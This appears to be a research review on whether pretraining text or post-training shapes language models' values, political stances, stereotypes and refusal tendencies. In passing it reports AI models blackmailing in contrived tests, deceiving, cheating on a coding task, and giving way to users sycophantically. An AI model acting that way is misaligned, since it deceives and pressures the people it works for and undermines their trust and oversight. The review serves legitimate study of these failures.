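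Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the blackmail primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The published experiments show only that adding stories about well-behaved AI helps, which could be true whatever the original cause was. To test Anthropic's claim directly, the researchers would have to train a model without the evil-AI stories, as *Alignment Pretraining* did at a much smaller scale.

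The team also reduced misaligned behaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. In three tests, 3 million tokens of these chats reduced such behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. The quality of the explanations was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit the constitution better, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right often works better than only demonstrating it.

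Documents taught models facts about the constitution better than chats with the same content did. The researchers suggest that this is because models usually learn facts from documents, while a chat may teach them that the assistant makes up facts about itself. The benefits of the documents remained after reinforcement learning on safety tasks. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe, so they hadn't fully adopted the character the documents describe.

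### Whether people should write less about dangerous AI

Several people who replied to Turner's post objected to the idea that people should stop publishing stories and warnings about misaligned AI because they might make models worse. One asked him to state clearly that developers should change how they train models, and that public discussion should not have to change. Turner added a note agreeing, and pointed out that self-censorship would hardly matter among trillions of other tokens. Another commenter argued that if unfiltered human writing can make AIs dangerous, people need to discuss the danger so that developers know to filter it. By this argument, avoiding the subject would help only if everything else people write were safe to train on, and it is too late for that because films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* already exist.

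The experiments also give little reason to keep discussion of AI misconduct out of pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents in which an AI behaves well to an unfiltered corpus reduced misaligned choices much more than filtering did. Doing both reduced them a little further in base models, but the extra benefit largely disappeared after post-training. Many of the added documents describe the misaligned option and explain why the AI rejects it. Removing all discussion of misconduct could also leave a model less able to recognise it, and less useful to researchers studying how AI systems fail.

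Another objection is that the effect may not matter for very capable AIs. One commenter expected such systems to work out for themselves that deception can be useful, whatever their training text contained. Turner replied that he was concerned about the text making a model more likely to deceive, not about the model knowing that deception exists. The commenter accepted that this could happen in current models but thought it would matter less after several generations of self-improvement. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project also plays down the risk from publishing scenarios such as its own *AI 2027*. The experiments can't settle this disagreement, because none of the models tested was capable enough to find deceptive strategies without learning them from text.

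## What survives instruction and preference training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, models pretrained on different text about AI still made different choices after identical post-training. Researchers disagree about how common such lasting effects are. Some find that post-training largely sets the values an assistant expresses, while others find that differences between base models persist after it.

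### Stances before and after fine-tuning

*Value Drifts* followed four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and then preference training. The researchers collected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the stance of each answer. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

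The fine-tuning data was either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. With WildChat, the probability that Llama 3 3B's answers about immigration were neutral rose by 0.38, coming close to its peak within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, it rose by only 0.01, while the probability of supportive answers rose by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, since 72% of the WildChat examples related to the test questions were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the effect on the model's stances was unintentional.

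The researchers then applied three methods of preference training. PPO trains a separate reward model to score answers, then reinforces the answers that score well, with a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model. DPO skips the reward model and raises the probability of preferred answers over rejected ones, relative to the fine-tuned model. SimPO doesn't use the fine-tuned model as a reference, and it mostly stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. The table shows how much the probability of a neutral answer changed after training on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset.

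| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

*Value Drifts* describes these changes as minimal. Most are smaller than the effect of WildChat, but all nine are shifts away from neutrality, and the largest exceeds the rise in support that Alpaca caused on immigration. A safer conclusion is that ordinary preference training changes stances less than fine-tuning does.

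The researchers suspected that the preference data was the reason, because its preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style and length but seldom in stance. To test this, they had a language model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When DPO rewarded the supporting answers, Llama 3 3B's support on immigration rose by 0.53. When it rewarded the opposing answers, the model moved only part of the way toward opposition. PPO changed almost nothing in either case, though its changes were larger with a weaker penalty. Preference training can therefore change a model's stances if the data contrasts them, but some methods keep the model close to its starting point.

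This is good causal evidence about post-training, but the researchers deliberately did not study pretraining or test how much of each base model's stance remained in the final answers. Some of the early change may also reflect a base model learning to answer the question at all, since GPT-4o could easily have labelled a rambling continuation as neutral.

### Ranking 265 values in Olmo 3

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tested Olmo 3 7B at five stages of its existing training pipeline: the base model, a first round of fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, a second on ordinary instructions, DPO, and reinforcement learning.

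Their test has about 44,000 questions, each of which gives the model a chance to favour one of two values, such as "luxury" or "trauma responsiveness". A language model compares the answer with sample answers graded from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). The value with the higher grade wins that contest. A Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies some chess ratings, then gives each value *i* a score *sᵢ* so that

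P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))

fits the results as well as possible. A value that leads another by one point should win 73% of their contests. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, which introduced this use of the method, tested whether such scores predict contests left out of the calculation. Accuracy ranged from 62% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88% for Grok 4, compared with 50% for guessing, so a ranking describes some models much better than others.

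Olmo's ranking of values changed most in the second round of fine-tuning and in DPO, less in the first round, and least in reinforcement learning. Safety-related values rose during fine-tuning and fell during DPO.

But much of this movement may come from a change in how often the model refuses requests. For some values, the sample answer with the highest grade is a refusal. The strongest way to favour "intellectual property rights", for example, may be to refuse to reproduce a book. A model that starts refusing more requests will therefore score higher on many values at once, even if it weighs them against one another as before. Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from Olmo refusing less often.

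They also wrote a new version of the test with questions and sample answers chosen to avoid refusals. The changes in values still correlated with the values' original link to refusal, though less strongly. So refusal doesn't fully explain the changes, and a broader tendency towards caution may have changed too. Either way, the test seems to have detected a few large shifts, so its 265 values shouldn't count as 265 separate pieces of evidence.

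The refusal result may also explain why DPO mattered more here than in *Value Drifts*. A preference dataset can contain little disagreement about immigration but many pairs in which one answer helps and the other refuses. Sun and colleagues predicted the order of the value changes during DPO fairly well from the dataset alone (rank correlation 0.74) by comparing the model's internal activity on preferred and rejected answers. However, they think this method was probably detecting refusal as well.

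### Freedom and love in reward models

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, then train it to predict which answers people prefer. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the reward model keeps some of the original model's values after this training.

Researchers examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words from a psychological dictionary. Some of these words concern agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and others communion, the forming of relationships ("love", "family").

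Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on prompts for the worst thing ever, so the models weren't just scoring certain words higher regardless of the question. The effect was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, but the gap was smaller for Llama-based models, which averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, than for Gemma-based models, which averaged 5 and 0.

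The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to these words. To find out whether it was a major difference or one the dictionary had happened to pick out, Christian and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned versions over their whole shared vocabulary. If Gemma gives a word the probability *p* and Llama gives it *q*, the word's score is

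½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the list, and the second measures how strongly Llama prefers the word. A word with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5 scores 0.48. Of about 85,500 entries, "freedom" scored highest and "love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. Llama also favoured "freedom" over "love" more than Gemma did in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

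### How much preference data closes the gap

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same data and settings for both. When they trained on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant.

They also varied the amount of training data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data reduced the gap, while the choice between two data sources mattered little. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma. In a further test, reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after training on that amount. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models kept a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's method is designed to preserve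 the original model's language abilities and may preserve its preferences too.

The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters. Training all the parameters might have removed more of the difference. One-word answers are also very different from what an assistant says about a real dilemma. Still, the data and settings were identical, so the starting model is the likely source of the gap. The experiment doesn't show which feature of that model is responsible, because Llama and Gemma differ in architecture and vocabulary as well as corpus, and the researchers didn't vary the pretraining text.

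The result matters for assistants because reward models help determine which answers post-training reinforces. A developer trying to align one company's model with human judgements could therefore introduce preferences from another company's pretraining.

### Stereotypes in sentence probabilities

Social stereotypes are among the most stable effects of pretraining. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested over 780 saved versions of open models by comparing the probabilities the models gave to paired sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed fairly stable through midtraining and post-training.

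The preference was stronger for stereotypes whose words occurred together more often in samples of the model's own corpus. This correlation was absent before training and appeared within the first few thousand steps. The researchers also compared 25 one-billion-parameter models trained on different data and found that changing the corpus had inconsistent effects. Removing Reddit brought the gender score closer to balance on both tests, but moved the race score in opposite directions on the two tests. The comparison provides causal evidence that the corpus affects stereotypes, but it doesn't show that removing a particular source reliably reduces them.

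Yahia and colleagues also copied internal activity between base models and their post-trained versions. They first scrambled the word for the social group, which weakened the stereotyped preference, then restored the model's activity at one position. Activity from the post-trained model restored the base model's preference about as well as the base model's own activity did, and the reverse was also true. The two models therefore seem to represent the stereotype in much the same way.

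An assistant could prefer the stereotyped sentence in this test and still decline to call Italians lazy when a user asks. The test measures associations in the model, while *Value Drifts* measures what a model writes in reply to a question, so their different results don't conflict.

### Partisan structure behind neutral answers

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) examined both internal activity and written answers in the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam used a classifier trained on the Instruct model's activity as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The classifier gives a direction in the model's internal space that separates Republican from Democratic tweets well.

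Tam gave both models 84 sentence openings, mostly about politics, history or science. The base model often took a side, but not always the same one. It completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The Instruct model described the health proposal and summarised arguments about abortion. Along the partisan direction, the base model's scores had a range of 1.75, compared with 0.40 for the Instruct model.

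Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Five features responded to recognisable political messages, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some of these were active in the base model on a few prompts, but all five were inactive in the Instruct model on every prompt. Tam then added two of the features to the models' internal activity while they wrote. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" with one feature and "a moral imperative" with the other, but the Instruct model described them neutrally both times.

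Tam concludes that post-training disconnected partisan structure from the model's answers without removing it. The disconnection is well supported for the prompts tested, but whether the structure remains depends on what counts as structure. An assistant has to distinguish Republican from Democratic positions to describe them fairly, so a direction that separates the two is evidence of knowledge, not necessarily of a hidden preference. The model's internal activity also changed a great deal, with only 28% of the active features on a typical prompt the same before and after post-training.

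Earlier work offers better evidence that the structure can still affect answers. It found that pushing the Instruct model along the full partisan direction changed what the model wrote. At equal settings, such a push moves the partisan score about eight times as far as adding one of the political features does, so the Instruct model's answers may change only under strong pushes. Tam also acknowledges that the study covers only one model and that its classifier was trained on the Instruct version, so the base model's scores can't be read as left or right.

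Tam also argues that the left lean in other studies may come partly from questionnaires that force a model to agree or disagree when it would normally present both sides. This could explain why models write neutral answers but get left-leaning test scores, though not a lean in the wording of open-ended answers.

### Whether models spring back

If post-training only covers up what a model learned earlier, it should be easy to undo. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to their pretrained behaviour. Their theory treats training as compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. If a model trained on two datasets is then trained on a small amount of new data, its fit to each original dataset should worsen in inverse proportion to that dataset's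 size, much as the weaker of two springs joined end to end stretches more. Because a pretraining corpus is vastly larger than any post-training dataset, further training should undo the effects of post-training first.

The derivation assumes that the model learns from all the data together. In practice, post-training comes after pretraining, and the order can matter a great deal, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theory.

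In the first experiment, the researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained each version on answers from the others. Training loss was lower when a later version was trained on an earlier version's answers than when the reverse was done, in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, though, and a lower loss could just mean that the earlier version's answers were easier to predict.

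In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then tried to reverse the training with up to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. The models given the most examples in the first stage lost that behaviour fastest at first, and then the decline levelled off. The initial decline was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

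This shows that a little opposing data can undo a lot of fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because the second dataset itself trained the model towards unsafe answers or negative reviews. A model that starts further from those answers also has more room to move towards them. Training on unrelated, neutral text would have tested the spring idea more directly.

A model whose fine-tuning has been reversed still differs from one that never had that fine-tuning. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models at the point where reverse training had brought their scores back to the starting level. Models that had trained on positive reviews still predicted those reviews better. In one set of runs, the average log-probability per token was −3.000 without that earlier training, −2.893 after 128 steps of it and −2.874 after 1,024. Each token was therefore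 about 13% more likely on average after 1,024 steps than without the training. Models with more of the earlier training also relearned the behaviour faster.

How easily later training removes a preference also depends on the method. In their survey-answer experiments, Liu and colleagues further trained eleven fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which ranged from always siding with Republicans to almost always siding with Democrats. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers brought all of them back to an even split, while DPO on balanced data changed them little. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning couldn't restore balance from some starting points, whatever the mix of answers.

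A model's training history affected how easily a prompt could change its answers, even when its final answers looked similar to another model's. Among models that leaned Republican after two stages of training, those that already leaned that way after the first stage changed 2% of their answers under a prompt meant to override their preference, compared with 10% for those that had been neutral after the first stage. Fine-tuning created all of these preferences, so the result shows that a learned value can persist, but not that values from pretraining are equally persistent.

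### Why both positions have evidence

The studies partly disagree because they vary different things. *Value Drifts* gave the same base model different fine-tuning data, while Christian and colleagues gave different base models the same preference data. Each found that the factor it varied had an effect, but neither design shows which influence is larger.

Studies that vary both the base model and its later training are better suited to comparing their influence, and two of them found that the base model mattered more. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped instruction data between base models and measured cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement). The resulting models resembled others with the same pretraining more than others with the same instruction data. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues,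 2025) used a psychological model of polite speech to measure how models balance competing aims. Values shifted a lot early in post-training, but the base model and its pretraining data had more persistent effects than the feedback data or the training method. Neither study measured political opinions, though, and fine-tuning data may influence those more.

The form of the prompt probably matters too. Suppose example conversations make up 0.01% of a model's training text, but a prompt laid out as a chat is 100,000 times as likely to appear in them as in the rest of the text. Under the mixture formula, those conversations would have 91% of the weight in the model's answer. For a bare sentence about Italians, without the chat layout, the web text would keep nearly all of the weight. The formula doesn't account for the order of training, but it may explain why a small dataset can determine an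 assistant's replies while leaving many of the model's other associations in place.

How much a value changes also depends on whether post-training addresses it. Olmo's training contained many examples of refusing or helping, and its refusal-related values moved a lot. Ordinary preference pairs rarely contrast opinions on immigration, and stances moved less until the researchers supplied pairs that did. Few annotators probably choose an answer according to whether it favours freedom or love, which may be why that difference takes so many examples to remove. The amount of data also matters, but 100,000 pairs about coding and cookery could change a political stance less than a few thousand about politics.

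Research on sycophancy shows how pretraining and later training can both shape the same disposition. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 saved versions. In one test, a user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend who is allergic to nuts. The researchers supply the assistant's first verdict, that this was wrong, and the user then either disagrees or makes an irrelevant remark. They measure how much more often the model abandons that verdict after the disagreement than after the irrelevant remark.

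Most models already gave way to pressure before post-training, and post-training changed the overall amount by a median of only 0.11 in either direction. But it largely determined which questions a model gave way on. For Tülu 3 8B, using the version saved after preference training to predict these questions removed 85% of the error that remained after accounting for the model's answers without pressure, while using a sibling trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. A developer who checked only the average could easily miss that two models from the same base fail on different questions.

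Midtraining can also make a model give way more. In Olmo 3 7B, the measure of giving way rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction-like data entered the mix. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never followed misleading cues, and that the rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% with supervised fine-tuning. Its stricter count included only questions the model had known how to answer, which may explain the low rate in base models.

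### Evidence from commercial models

Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and their post-training was often much simpler than a commercial developer's, so it is unclear how far the results apply to leading assistants. Larger models could retain more from pretraining, and the growing gap between Llama and Gemma is weak evidence that they do. But companies can use far more post-training data and aim it at the behaviour they want to change.

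Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a coding task that tempts a model to cheat, along with 50,000 real user prompts. The fine-tuned models behaved much like the released ones, so the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, seem to have added little to these properties.

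This result agrees with *Value Drifts* about the order of importance within post-training, but it doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining, because every model in the comparison had both. The researchers limit the claim to Gemini and say it may not hold for future versions. Their follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. It examines negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test, and considers seven explanations for the failure. So even when fine-tuning brings out a trait, deleting the examples that visibly display it may not prevent it.
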